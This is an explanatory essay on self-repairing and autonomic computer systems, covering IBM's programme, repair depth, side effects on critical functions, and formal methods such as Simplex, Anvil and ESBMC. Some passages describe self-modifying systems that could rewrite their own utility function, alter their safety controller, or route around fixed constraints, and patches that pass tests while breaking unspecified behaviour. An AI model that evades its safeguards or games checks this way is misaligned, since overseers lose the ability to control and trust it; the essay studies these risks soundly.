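# Self-repairing computer systems and unintended changes to critical functions

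## What self-repairing computer systems are and where the idea came from

A self-repairing computer system detects, diagnoses and corrects its own faults without waiting for a person. Repairs range from restarting a stopped program to changing its code. Engineers also call this ability self-healing. Since 2001, many have treated it as one part of autonomic computing, IBM's name for computer systems that manage themselves according to high-level goals that people set ("autonomous computing" is a common variant). Large data centres depend on this kind of automation because they have too many machines, and too many settings on each machine, for staff to monitor.

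A system that is allowed to change settings, move data or replace code to repair itself can also do damage. While fixing one fault, it may change something that had to stay as it was, such as a backup schedule, an access rule or the arithmetic in a set of accounts. There is some reason to expect this more often in larger systems, because each additional setting under automatic control is one more thing a repair can disturb. The evidence on whether this happens in practice, and how often, is uneven.

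### IBM's argument from complexity

Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, introduced the idea in March 2001 in a keynote address to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard University. A month later IBM started Project eLiza to build self-managing abilities into its servers and storage. In October Horn followed with a manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, which named complexity as the largest obstacle facing the computer industry. Some operating environments already had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. Horn cited estimates that supporting a billion people online would require more than 200 million technical staff, close to the population of the United States.

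Horn did not think hiring more people would solve the problem. A single server could be configured in hundreds of ways, a company might run thousands of servers and other devices, and the right combination of settings could change within minutes or seconds. He wrote that human administrators would never keep up because there were "too many variables to monitor and adjust". IBM originally wanted automatic repair because there were so many variables, which is now a reason to worry about it. Horn also admitted the paradox that making computing simpler for administrators would require more complex systems.

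The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, temperature and digestion without conscious effort. Horn used the comparison to argue that automating the parts of a computer system one at a time would not be enough, because they are coupled, meaning that changing one variable changes others. In the body, a faster heartbeat without a matching change in breathing and blood pressure would be disastrous.

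The manifesto's proposals for repair were fairly modest. Healing meant bringing redundant or underused components into service as spare parts, at first under rules written by human experts and later under rules the systems discovered themselves. Horn gave immediate action precedence over diagnosis because finding the root cause of a failure takes time and customers want their service back. This choice affects safety, because a system that acts before anyone knows the cause can repair the wrong thing.

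### Four aims and a control loop

The manifesto listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system. IBM soon reduced them to four, which two of its researchers, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, set out in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), the paper that became the field's standard reference. Self-configuration meant that components install and connect themselves under policies that specify the desired result but not the method. Self-optimization meant that a system continually adjusts its own parameters to improve performance or lower cost. Self-healing meant that it detects, diagnoses and repairs localized faults in hardware and software. Self-protection meant that it defends itself as a whole against attacks and against cascading failures that self-healing has not corrected. Kephart and Chess expected the boundaries between the four to blur over time. Self-healing already overlaps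 with self-configuration, because changing a system's configuration is one of the most common ways to repair it.

The same mechanism serves all four aims. Software called an autonomic manager looks after a managed element, which can be a server, database, network or program. The manager repeats a control loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, using a shared store of knowledge about the system. Engineers call this loop MAPE-K for short.

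*The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a talk by IBM's director of strategy for the programme, follows one simple rule through the loop. The rule applies to servers of a certain type and has a stated business value of 10. If an "application stopped" event arrives while a particular service is running, the decision is to restart the application.

1. *Monitor.* The manager receives the event through a sensor, an interface for reading the managed element, and retrieves the current state of the service.
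2. *Analyse.* It checks the event and the state against the rule to determine whether anything needs to change.
3. *Plan.* It creates or selects a plan, which in this case has a single step.
4. *Execute.* It issues the restart command through an effector, the interface for changing the managed element. Monitoring then continues, and the next readings show whether the application is running.

The knowledge store holds rules like this one and items such as a database that matches patterns in log files to known solutions. Managers can also form a hierarchy, where an upper manager turns business goals into narrower goals for the managers below it. Little of this was in use in 2004; Telford placed most customers at the stage of hand-set parameters and scripts.

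### An accounting system that upgrades itself

Kephart and Chess illustrated self-healing with an autonomic accounting system that receives an upgrade containing five new software modules. Minutes after installation, regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that worked before, find faulty output in three of the modules. A drawing in the paper shows the old and new versions agreeing on two amounts but not on a third, which has dropped from $1,102.98 to $102.98. The system immediately reverts to the old version.

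Afterwards, a component called the problem determiner diagnoses the fault. It gets a map of the dependencies between modules from another component, which probes the system periodically. It then uses the map and the log files to infer which of the three suspect modules caused the fault, and sends a ticket with the diagnostic information to a software developer, who debugs the module and releases it for future upgrades.

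So a human programmer still writes the fix. The same is true in the paper's general account of self-healing, where the system looks for a known patch that matches its diagnosis, installs it and tests again, or alerts a programmer if none exists. Some descriptions from the period went further. Behar's *Computer, Heal Thyself*, an early magazine report on IBM's plans, described software agents that would "automatically rewrite corrupt code", though this may have meant only restoring damaged files from clean copies.

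In the accounting example, the system recovered because a test happened to cover the amount that changed and the old version was still available. If the upgrade had changed a function that no test covered, such as tax rounding, the system would have kept running the new version.

### How deep a repair goes

Repairs differ in how much of the system they change, and it helps to order them by depth.

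A restart is the shallowest repair. It leaves code and stored settings alone and discards only the program's working state in memory. Armando Fox of Stanford and David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley, built a research programme called recovery-oriented computing largely on this kind of repair. In *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, Fox recommends reducing recovery to a few simple operations, such as rebooting or adding and removing a machine, each causing so little disruption that a false alarm does little harm. That condition is important because automatic diagnosis makes mistakes, and a shallow repair limits the damage.

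Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state or version, as the accounting system did. It is deeper because it discards every change made since then, including ones people wanted, such as a security update or a day's ledger entries. The system loses those changes unless it can replay them after the undo, as an e-mail server built by Patterson's group could.

In reconfiguration, the manager changes settings or moves resources without changing the code, for example by giving a database more memory or sending traffic to spare servers. Unlike restart and rollback, which aim to return the system to a state in which it has already worked, reconfiguration can produce a combination of settings that nobody has run before.

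Rewriting code changes what the program does. The result is usually checked with tests, which cover only part of the program's behaviour. Researchers therefore call a code change that passes all available tests a "plausible patch", whether or not it is correct. Kephart and Chess left rewriting code to people, but automatic repair programs and, more recently, AI agents have since begun to do it.

Depth measures how much a repair changes and is only a rough guide to harm. A rollback that erases a day of payments does far more damage than a poor one-line patch to a display screen.

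### Managed variables, critical functions and side effects

In another of Telford's examples, a business storage system has several managers. One must keep 95 percent of small reads for the most valued transactions under 10 milliseconds. Another must be able to recover the storage within 15 minutes of a failure. Others synchronize the log files every five minutes so that there is recent data to recover from.

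Read time, recovery time and the interval between synchronizations are managed variables, meaning settings, resources or states that a manager may change or tries to hold at a target. Real systems have many of these. Kephart and Chess wrote that a single large database or middleware product has hundreds of tunable parameters, and Telford (2004) spoke of thousands across one company's systems in a companion talk, *The Autonomic Computing Vision*.

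A critical function is one whose loss or alteration does more harm than the fault being repaired. Data recovery is critical compared with a fault that slows reads, because slow reads irritate customers for an hour, while a company that cannot recover its records after a disk failure may lose them permanently.

A side effect is a change that a repair causes in something it was not meant to change. Suppose reads become slow and the first manager speeds them up by taking disk capacity away from log synchronization, which uses the same disks. Reads return to target, but the logs fall behind, and nobody notices until a disk fails. Telford did not describe such a failure, but his policies allow it. Each policy has a business value field for settling trade-offs, but the value is "very high" in all of them, so the field cannot show which policy should take priority.

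### What the designers themselves warned of

Kephart and Chess observed that tuning one large subsystem can have unanticipated effects on the entire system. They were describing manual tuning, and they proposed automation as the remedy. But subsystems still affect one another when the tuning is automated. An automated manager that adjusts parameters all day will encounter this problem more often than a person who adjusts them once a month, and it will do better only if its model of the system includes the parts that its adjustments affect.

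Kephart and Chess's second warning was that self-management would greatly reduce human error in operation but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in specifying what the system should achieve. Such errors would also be hard to trace, because a policy acts on the system's configuration indirectly, through many automatic decisions. Kephart and Chess wanted systems to apply extra validation to goals that were inconsistent, dangerous or impossible to meet. If that failed, the systems would fall back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior". They did not explain how an engineer would give a computer such notions, which is the central problem in protecting a critical function that nobody thought to write into the policy.

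Their third warning was about managers that adapt to one another. The standard mathematical results on machine learning assume one learner in a fairly stable environment. When the environment consists largely of other learners, each adjustment prompts further adjustments elsewhere, and the process is not guaranteed to settle down. The instabilities they cited came from research on competing software agents that set prices. That setting differs from a data centre, but the feedback between the agents has the same form.

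Testing offered less protection than the accounting example suggests. Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as a real one, so they proposed running new components in the live system beside older, trusted ones. Behar quoted a computer scientist outside IBM, Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Texas at Austin, who supported autonomic computing but feared "an eventual catastrophe" comparable to the stock market crash of 1987, to which automated trading had contributed. These were all informed expectations, as nobody in 2003 had measured the rate of side effects.

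### Patterson's objection

Horn's ultimate goal was to keep complexity hidden. He hoped that customers would one day think about their computers about as often as they think about their heartbeats. David Patterson was uneasy with this. According to Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing*, his model was the computer of the starship Enterprise, whose workings engineers can still reach and understand. He did not want to build a HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001* whose unpredictable behaviour people can stop only by disconnecting it.

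The reasoning behind the image appears in *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001), a position paper from May 2001, which argued that failures of hardware, software and people are all inevitable. It cited studies that attributed 42 percent of failures in one family of fault-tolerant machines in the mid-1980s to administrators, and more than half of failures in another in 1993 to human operators. Brown and Patterson concluded that people need regular practice on the real system, like a fire drill, because they will have to step in whenever automatic recovery falls short. Someone at IBM might instead have read those figures as a case for removing the operator.

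They also distrusted the repair machinery, writing that recovery code is hard to test and is therefore often untested or faulty. They borrowed the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", in which small failures interact in hidden ways with the systems meant to handle them. On that view, automatic repair can itself cause an outage, and an operator who cannot see what it has done will have trouble undoing it.

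The objection does not rule out IBM's design, because Horn mostly had in mind users and business owners, who do not want to see how the machine works, and Kephart and Chess's accounting system reports its diagnosis to a developer. IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005), a set of conference slides, even adopts the image of the Enterprise computer, presenting it as the future of the field and crediting Patterson. However, Kephart (2011), in *Autonomic Computing*, reviewed the first ten years of publications and found that studies of how people interact with autonomic systems had never been common and had died out by 2006.

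### From IBM's programme to cloud automation

*Big Blue Big on Self-Managing Computers* (Boulton, 2002) reported that IBM formed an Autonomic Computing unit under Alan Ganek in October 2002. About six years into the programme, Telford told Datamation that IBM had delivered more than 500 autonomic features in over 100 products. The same article described IBM as almost the only champion of the market. The count does not show how many of those features changed anything without a person's approval.

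The programme then gradually moved into cloud computing, the renting of computing capacity from large shared data centres. In November 2008, *IBM Turns To Cloud Management* (Foley, 2008) noted that a director in the autonomic division was working to align its work with IBM's cloud computing work. By 2010 Telford was IBM's vice president of cloud services, and *Thought Leaders In Cloud Computing* (Mitra, Chacin and Mallik, 2010) includes an interview with him in that role.

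In his review of the decade, Kephart counted more than 8,000 papers and 200 patents, and saw good progress in applying feedback control to individual elements. But he found little new theory and few prototypes that tackled several aims at once, and work on self-healing benchmarks had mostly stalled. Researchers still needed to understand how interacting control loops behave, so the problem raised in the third warning of 2003 remained unsolved eight years later.

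He also saw the ideas moving to cloud providers, which take over the management of machines from the companies that outsource to them. Some providers run highly standardized equipment, which is easier to automate. Cloud platforms now routinely restart failed programs, replace failed machines and add servers as demand rises. They do this with loops that compare the system's actual state with a declared target, much as IBM proposed, although few of their engineers would call the result autonomic computing. Interactions between automated managers remain a problem. A conflict between two copies of one automated process set off the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025.

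### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what must happen, or what no system can guarantee, but only for systems that meet its assumptions. Experiments are the most direct way to show cause, because researchers can introduce a known fault, let the repair run and count what else changed. However, they usually require a system small enough to rebuild, and they measure only the side effects that someone thought to look for. A case report shows that a repair damaged a real system, and a good one traces the steps. Case reports are weak evidence of how often this happens, because companies publish accounts of their worst failures but rarely of the thousands of repairs that drew no attention. Estimating frequency requires large samples of deployed systems or surveys of the people who run them. Both depend on what operators noticed and wrote down, so they can miss repairs that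 altered a critical function without anyone noticing.

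## Theory: can a system prove that a repair leaves critical functions unchanged?

Kephart and Chess's accounting system relied on regression tests to catch a bad upgrade. A stronger safeguard would be to prove, before the repair goes live, that every critical function still works. But nobody has written down everything a real system must keep doing, so there is no complete list of things to prove. Even when a requirement is written down, no general method can decide for every program whether the program meets it. Engineers have found several ways to work around the limits on checking. The missing list is the harder problem, because a proof covers only the requirements that someone has written down.

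### A patch that passes its tests

Suppose a backup server deletes old copies when its disk fills up. A ten-line Python function chooses which ones to delete. It receives a list of copies, oldest first, and the number to keep. A copy counts as verified once a trial restore from it has succeeded.

```python
def to_delete(backups, keep):
    doomed = []
    verified = [b for b in backups if b.verified]
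    newest_good = verified[-1] if verified else None
    for b in backups:
        if len(backups) - len(doomed) < keep:
            break
        if b != newest_good:
            doomed.append(b)
    return doomed
```

The sixth line contains a bug. The sign `<` should be `<=`, and as it stands the function can delete one copy too many. The programmers have three tests, and every copy in them is verified:

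- With three copies and two to keep, the function should delete the oldest. It deletes two, so the test fails.
- With five copies and two to keep, it should delete the oldest three. It deletes four, so the test fails.
- With two copies and five to keep, it should delete nothing. This test passes.

A repair program could correct the one character. It could also replace everything below the first line with a single statement that returns the oldest surplus copies:

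```python
    return backups[:max(0, len(backups) - keep)]
```

Both repairs pass all three tests, and the rewrite looks tidier. But the old code never deleted the newest verified copy, however old it was, and the rewrite can. Suppose the server should keep two copies. Monday's is verified, but those from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday have all failed their trial restores. The one-character repair deletes Tuesday's and Wednesday's copies. The rewrite deletes Monday's and Tuesday's, leaving the company with no copy it can restore. The rewrite is a plausible patch in the strict sense, and experiments have since measured how often repair programs produce such patches.

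One more written requirement, that the newest verified copy never appears in the result, would have exposed the fault. A computer could then easily try every list of up to six copies, each verified or not, with between one and six to keep. That makes 762 cases, and a list of two copies is enough to show the fault. Whoever wrote the eighth line of the function knew about the requirement but never turned it into a test.

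Requirements that look complete can also have gaps. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gives the example of a program that sorts a list in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). The obvious requirement is that the output be in order, but a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. Sha therefore also forbids the program to change, add or delete any item. Sorting is one of the simplest tasks to specify, and a business system has thousands of behaviours that nobody has specified even this well.

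### Rice's theorem

Even if the requirement is written down, a system may be unable to check it for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does when it runs rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never deletes the newest verified copy" and "gives the same results as the old version" are both non-trivial semantic properties.

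The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1937 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program and input. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

Imagine that someone has a perfect checker for the backup requirement, and take any program A with any input.

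1. Write a new program T. It first runs A on the input and ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like the faulty one-line rewrite.
2. Give the text of T to the checker, without running T.
3. If A never stops, T never gets as far as deleting anything, so the checker must answer "safe". If A does stop, T goes on to behave like the rewrite, so the checker must answer "unsafe".

The checker's answer therefore shows whether A stops. Since Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every A, the perfect checker cannot exist. With small adjustments, the same construction works for any other non-trivial property.

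The theorem rules out a single checker that gives the right answer about every program, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. The proof for the one-character repair is one sentence long: the only statement that marks a copy for deletion runs only when that copy is not the newest verified one. Bounded checks, such as the 762 cases above, are also possible, and they settle the question for lists up to a certain length.

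A checker can also be cautious, approving a repair only when it finds a proof and rejecting everything else. Compilers for many programming languages already check types this way. Such a checker never approves a repair that breaks the written requirement, but Rice's theorem implies that, if it always gives an answer, it must reject some good repairs. Each of those rejections leaves a fault in place until a person intervenes. This delay matters for autonomic computing, where Horn had put quick action ahead of diagnosis.

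In practice the theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a repair system does not have to deal with arbitrary programs. Its designers can limit it to proposing kinds of repairs for which the proof is easy.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical computer that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

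The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from a set of axioms. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial software is, and what its designers know about the environment. They also include a utility function, a formula that scores expected future success, typically as the total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher systematically generates pairs, each made up of a candidate rewriting program and a proof, until it reaches a theorem of this form:

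utility(rewrite now) > utility(leave the software alone and keep searching)

The machine then runs the rewriting program. Its proofs cannot contain invalid steps, because the instructions that extend a proof can add only axioms, valid inferences and observed facts about the machine's own memory.

The right-hand side of the inequality, "keep searching", covers every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the machine does not settle for a small gain that would prevent a larger one. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent. He argues that the same reasoning answers the worry that a harmless first change might open the way to destructive ones, because the utility of the first change already counts everything that follows from it.

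The machine can never make some improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore a rewrite whose value it cannot prove. Limits on time and memory rule out many more. Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct situations in which no useful rewrite is provable, but he considers Rice's theorem largely irrelevant to a machine that meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. His view seems fair. If the machine finds no proof, it does not change itself, so its functions stay the same but its faults remain unrepaired.

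The guarantee is only as good as the axioms and the utility function. If the real hardware departs from its description, the proof does not apply to it. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests a probabilistic version, in which no theorem is certain.

The utility function matters even more for critical functions. Suppose it rewards free disk space and fast service, and nothing in the axioms connects old backups with any later reward. The machine could then correctly prove that the one-line rewrite of the backup function is an improvement. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the rule that replaces "greater than" with "at least as great as". The machine could then drop a function that has no assigned value, even if it gained nothing by doing so.

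A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software. It may replace its utility function if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. It may delete its proof searcher in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever. A critical function is safe only as long as the utility function gives it enough weight. The later Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs.

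### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Sha leaves the complicated software unproven and instead proves a small component alongside it. He calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

In Sha's sorting example, the programmers have verified bubble sort, a slow but very simple method, and have failed to verify a much faster program. The fast program runs first, in a separate virtual machine. A small verified component allows it only to rearrange the items, then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program contains, and Sha points out that even a person could take that program's place.

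Software that controls a machine is harder to check in this way, because it may be impossible to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks what state the command would put the system in. It has a complex controller for normal operation, a simple verified controller in reserve, and a decision module that switches between them.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching rule. Admissible states are those that satisfy all the safety limits. Recoverable states are the subset of these from which the simple controller can guarantee that the system stays recoverable. A common rule is to shrink the recoverable set by the greatest distance the system could move before the next check, and to switch whenever the system leaves the reduced set. Suppose a server room must stay below 40 degrees, and the simple controller,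 which turns every fan to full speed, can hold that limit only if it starts at 36 or below. If the temperature can rise by half a degree a second and the decision module checks every two seconds, it must hand over to the simple controller at 35.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight software is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

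*S3A* (2012) notes that Simplex lets engineers replace the complex controller safely. This matters for self-repair because an automatic repair is in effect an upgrade that no person has reviewed. A system could rewrite its complex controller every hour without endangering the property that the simple one protects. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies the same reasoning to controllers that learn by trial and error, whose behaviour is also hard to verify.

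The backup server could also use this idea, with a few lines of separate code that remove the newest verified copy from any deletion list before the server acts on it. The protection would still work after the one-line rewrite and every later repair of the function.

For this to work, Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design guards only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes the safety controller or the decision module, the guarantee no longer holds. One remedy is to put both on a separate chip. Self-repairing software makes this protection harder to achieve, because a repair system often has permission to change everything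 on the machine, including the safety controller and the decision module. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel doubts that fixed parts could constrain a self-modifying AI of human ability, because its adaptive parts would find ways around them.

Simplex also needs a boundary that a computer can calculate and a simple fallback that can perform the critical function. For an aircraft, the boundary follows from physics, but a payroll system has nothing comparable because a wrong salary breaks no physical limit. Someone still has to decide which functions to guard, but that list is far shorter than a full description of the system.

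### Anvil: controllers that come with a proof

Cloud platforms offer a more direct test of what proof can do for self-repair. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, relies on controllers, narrow autonomic managers that each try to keep one service at its declared target. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for writing such controllers together with proofs that a computer checks. The team built three controllers, for the coordination service ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit.

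They call the property that they proved eventually stable reconciliation:

∀d: □( □desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d) )

Here d is a description of a target, desire(d) means that d is the current target, and match(d) means that the cluster matches it. The square means "now and always afterwards" and the diamond means "now or at some later time". In words, whenever the target stops changing, the controller eventually makes the cluster match it and keeps it matching.

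A ZooKeeper controller has to create a network service, then a configuration, then the servers. A typical bug appears if the controller crashes after creating the service. When it restarts, it checks only whether the service exists, so it never creates the configuration. A proof has to cover a crash at every point, including this one. Sun and colleagues found a similar bug while working on their own ZooKeeper controller, and then another in the established controller they had used as a reference. Extensive tests with injected faults had missed the bug in the established controller because it appears only with particular timing.

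The work was considerable but not prohibitive. The first proof of the property took about two person-months, and later ones took about two person-weeks. Together, the three controllers have 3,940 lines of executable code and 23,975 lines of proof.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. Crashes and failed requests may happen any number of times, but they must eventually stop. Kubernetes's built-in controllers, which sometimes update the same objects, must eventually allow the verified controller to act. The model of Kubernetes, the proof checker, the compiler and the operating system must all be correct. Similarly, the components of *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), a faster cluster manager with a formally checked design, must keep regaining contact for long enough to pass messages from end to end. These conditions normally hold, but they are least likely to hold during a large outage, when the most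 automatic repairs are needed. The theorem also does not limit how long the cluster may stay in a bad state before the faults stop.

The specification gap also affected these verified controllers. Sun and colleagues found no bugs in 854 crash tests, but they found one in 993 functional tests. The proof relied on an unverified description of ZooKeeper's interface, which left out configuration errors that keep the service running but unable to accept changes. The controller got stuck when one of these errors occurred.

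For critical functions, the more serious limit is that eventually stable reconciliation specifies only the cluster's final state and does not restrict what the controller may destroy while reaching it. The official RabbitMQ controller does not reduce the number of servers in a cluster because this could lose data. A controller that removed servers to meet a smaller target would still satisfy the property but might lose data. Sun and colleagues therefore proved separately for RabbitMQ that the number of servers never falls.

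That proof uncovered a side effect that their first safeguard had missed. They had already banned any reduction in the target. But when an operator deleted a large cluster and declared a smaller one, the old cluster's record could survive until Kubernetes cleaned it up, and the controller would take over that record and shrink it. The controller now waits for the cleanup to finish. The proof found this flaw, but only after someone had thought to state that the number must not fall. Sun and colleagues note that safety properties like this one often differ from controller to controller, so there is no general formula to copy.

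Anvil also cannot rule out conflicts with custom controllers outside its model. *Kivi* (2023) searches for harmful interactions between controllers, but it examines simplified models of them rather than their actual code, and the number of cluster layouts to check can grow exponentially with cluster size. Developers also do not always repair the bugs they know about. *Garen* (2026) analyzes 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers, many of them still unresolved. Developers often rejected proposed fixes because the changes broke compatibility or slowed the system down.

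### Checking repairs written by language models

Anvil's proofs cover controllers that people wrote in advance. When a language model writes a new repair, the proof has to be produced afterwards, with little human help. One approach is to let the model propose any patch but accept it only after a formal verifier has checked the repaired program.

Researchers have used the verifier ESBMC (Efficient SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checker) in software repair. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, trace its development from a tool for small embedded programs in 2009 to a component of what they call self-healing software. ESBMC finds a fault, a language model suggests new code, and ESBMC checks the result. If the check fails, the model can try again.

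The verifier unrolls the program to a fixed depth k, so that a loop becomes a finite series of steps. It combines these steps with the statement that the program breaks a given requirement, and passes the resulting formula to an automatic solver. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, they form a counterexample, a specific run in which the program breaks the requirement. If no such values exist, the program meets the requirement in every run up to depth k.

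The guarantee is therefore bounded. If the check on the backup function stops at lists of six copies, it will pass a patch that goes wrong only at the seventh. For programs with several threads running at the same time, ESBMC also limits how often a run may switch between them. A technique called k-induction can sometimes remove the limit on depth, so that the proof covers runs of any length. It shows that the requirement holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next.

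Even a check at unlimited depth would cover only the stated requirements. Some of the faults that ESBMC looks for, such as deadlocks and conflicting access to the same data, are errors in almost any program, so it can check for them without a description of what the program is for. This makes the checks easy to apply to code that a model has just written. But a patch can also pass them by removing the feature that caused the fault, because code that does nothing cannot deadlock. The one-line backup rewrite would pass these checks too.

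ESBMC's general ability as a verifier has good outside support, including 35 awards at an annual international competition. The evidence on repair is less independent. Cordeiro leads the tool's development and co-founded a company based on it, and the survey discloses that he and his colleagues wrote most of the main papers it reviews.

Other recent work verifies the monitoring around language models. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents four detectors for conflicts between AI agents working at the same time, with a machine-checked proof that each detector raises an alarm exactly when its written definition applies. The proof covers only the alarms, so an agent's repair of the conflict still needs a separate check.

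Dantas and colleagues also report that language models now help write what the verifier checks. In some projects the models propose loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time the loop repeats, and in others they translate specifications into a form the verifier can use. A wrong invariant does little harm if the verifier has to prove it before relying on it, but a wrong translation is more dangerous because the verifier may then correctly prove a requirement nobody intended.

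## Theory: how side effects grow with the number of managed variables

A large system has more critical functions to write down than a small one, and more things that a repair can disturb. How fast the danger grows depends on how the variables affect one another, and theorists with different assumptions about this have reached very different answers.

### Counting pairs and states

The simplest argument is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of variables. A system with n managed variables has n(n−1)/2 pairs that could interact. Ten variables make 45 pairs, 20 make 190, and 1,000 make 499,500. If each variable is an on-off switch, the system has 2ⁿ possible states. Ten switches have 1,024 states and 20 have 1,048,576. With 60 switches, a computer testing a million states per second would need more than 36,000 years to test them all.

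These numbers are weak evidence on their own, because most pairs of settings may not interact. The font size on a status page, for example, has no effect on the backup schedule. If each setting interacts with exactly four others, however large the system is, then 1,000 settings have 2,000 interacting pairs, and doubling the number of settings doubles the number of interacting pairs. If instead a fixed 1 percent of all pairs interact, 1,000 settings have about 5,000 interacting pairs, and doubling the number of settings roughly quadruples the number of interacting pairs.

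The risk from a single repair depends on how many other settings are coupled to the one it changes. Suppose that changing a setting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming each setting coupled to it, independently of the others. The repair then does some harm about 1 percent of the time with ten coupled settings, and about 63 percent of the time with 1,000. If the number of coupled settings stays at ten as the system grows, each repair is no more dangerous than before, but the larger system will still have more side effects in total because it needs more repairs.

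Engineers can also try to manage fewer variables. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, thought that a learning algorithm could not train quickly enough on the several hundred tunable parameters of a modern database. Someone would have to choose the one or two dozen most relevant, a task he called "highly non-trivial". An important parameter that is left out still affects the system, but the manager's model doesn't account for it.

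### A room that overcorrects

An invented example shows how a system can fail because of its size alone. A room holds n racks of servers, and each rack has a cooling unit with its own manager. Once a minute, every manager compares the temperature of its rack with the target and corrects a fraction k of the error. Engineers call k the gain. Because air spreads, each correction also changes the temperature of every other rack by a fraction c of the same amount:

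new error = old error − k × (old error) − k × c × (sum of the other racks' errors)

Let k be 0.8 and c be 0.1. A single rack that is one degree too warm is only 0.2 degrees too warm a minute later, and the error soon disappears. Suppose instead there are 17 racks, all one degree too warm. Each manager cools its own rack by 0.8 degrees, and the other 16 managers together cool that rack by 1.28 degrees. Each rack drops by 2.08 degrees and ends up 1.08 degrees too cold. The managers then overcorrect in the other direction, and the error grows by 8 percent every minute.

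In general, when all racks have the same error, each minute multiplies it by 1 − k(1+(n−1)c). The error dies out only if

k(1+(n−1)c) < 2

Errors that cancel across the room, with some racks too warm and others too cold, shrink by 72 percent a minute for any n, so the limit depends on the error that all racks share. The table shows rooms in which every rack starts one degree too warm.

| Racks | Total correction per degree of error | Error after 1 minute | Error after 30 minutes |
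|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | almost 0 |
| 15 | 1.92 | −0.92 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 17 | 2.08 | −1.08 | 10.1 |

The room settles with 15 racks, swings back and forth indefinitely with 16, and diverges with 17, although no manager has changed. An engineer who tested each manager alone, or any 15 of them together, would find nothing wrong. Kephart and Chess feared that managers that learn might never settle, but this example shows that managers following fixed rules can also fail to settle.

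The example is pessimistic in assuming that a correction affects every rack equally, however many there are. In practice, air mostly affects nearby racks. Real cooling units also have limited power, so the temperatures would swing between two extremes instead of growing forever.

### Ashby's three waiting times

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, studied self-correcting machines half a century before IBM's programme. His homeostat had four units that each moved a magnet and influenced the others. When a magnet moved too far, a switch changed the connections, and the machine kept trying new ones until it found a set that held every magnet within its limits. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby asked whether this method could work in a system as large as a brain.

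He supposed that a system has N variables, each with probability p of becoming stable in any given second. He then compared three arrangements.

- If all the variables must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds.
- If they can become stable one after another, each keeping the setting it has found, the average wait is N/p seconds.
- If they search separately at the same time, the wait is of the order of 1/p seconds.

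For 1,000 variables and a probability of one half, the simultaneous arrangement takes about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. The sequence takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes (Ashby printed 8 minutes, apparently an arithmetic error). The separate searches take seconds, or about 11 seconds by a stricter calculation, because the whole system has to wait for its slowest variable.

The number of variables is the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The difference depends on whether a variable can keep a good setting while the system searches for settings for the others. In the homeostat it usually could not, so adapting to a second environment generally destroyed the machine's adaptation to the first. This is the kind of side effect that matters for self-repair, because the machine lost a working function while fixing something else. When Ashby divided the system into separate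 parts, later adaptations did not disturb earlier ones.

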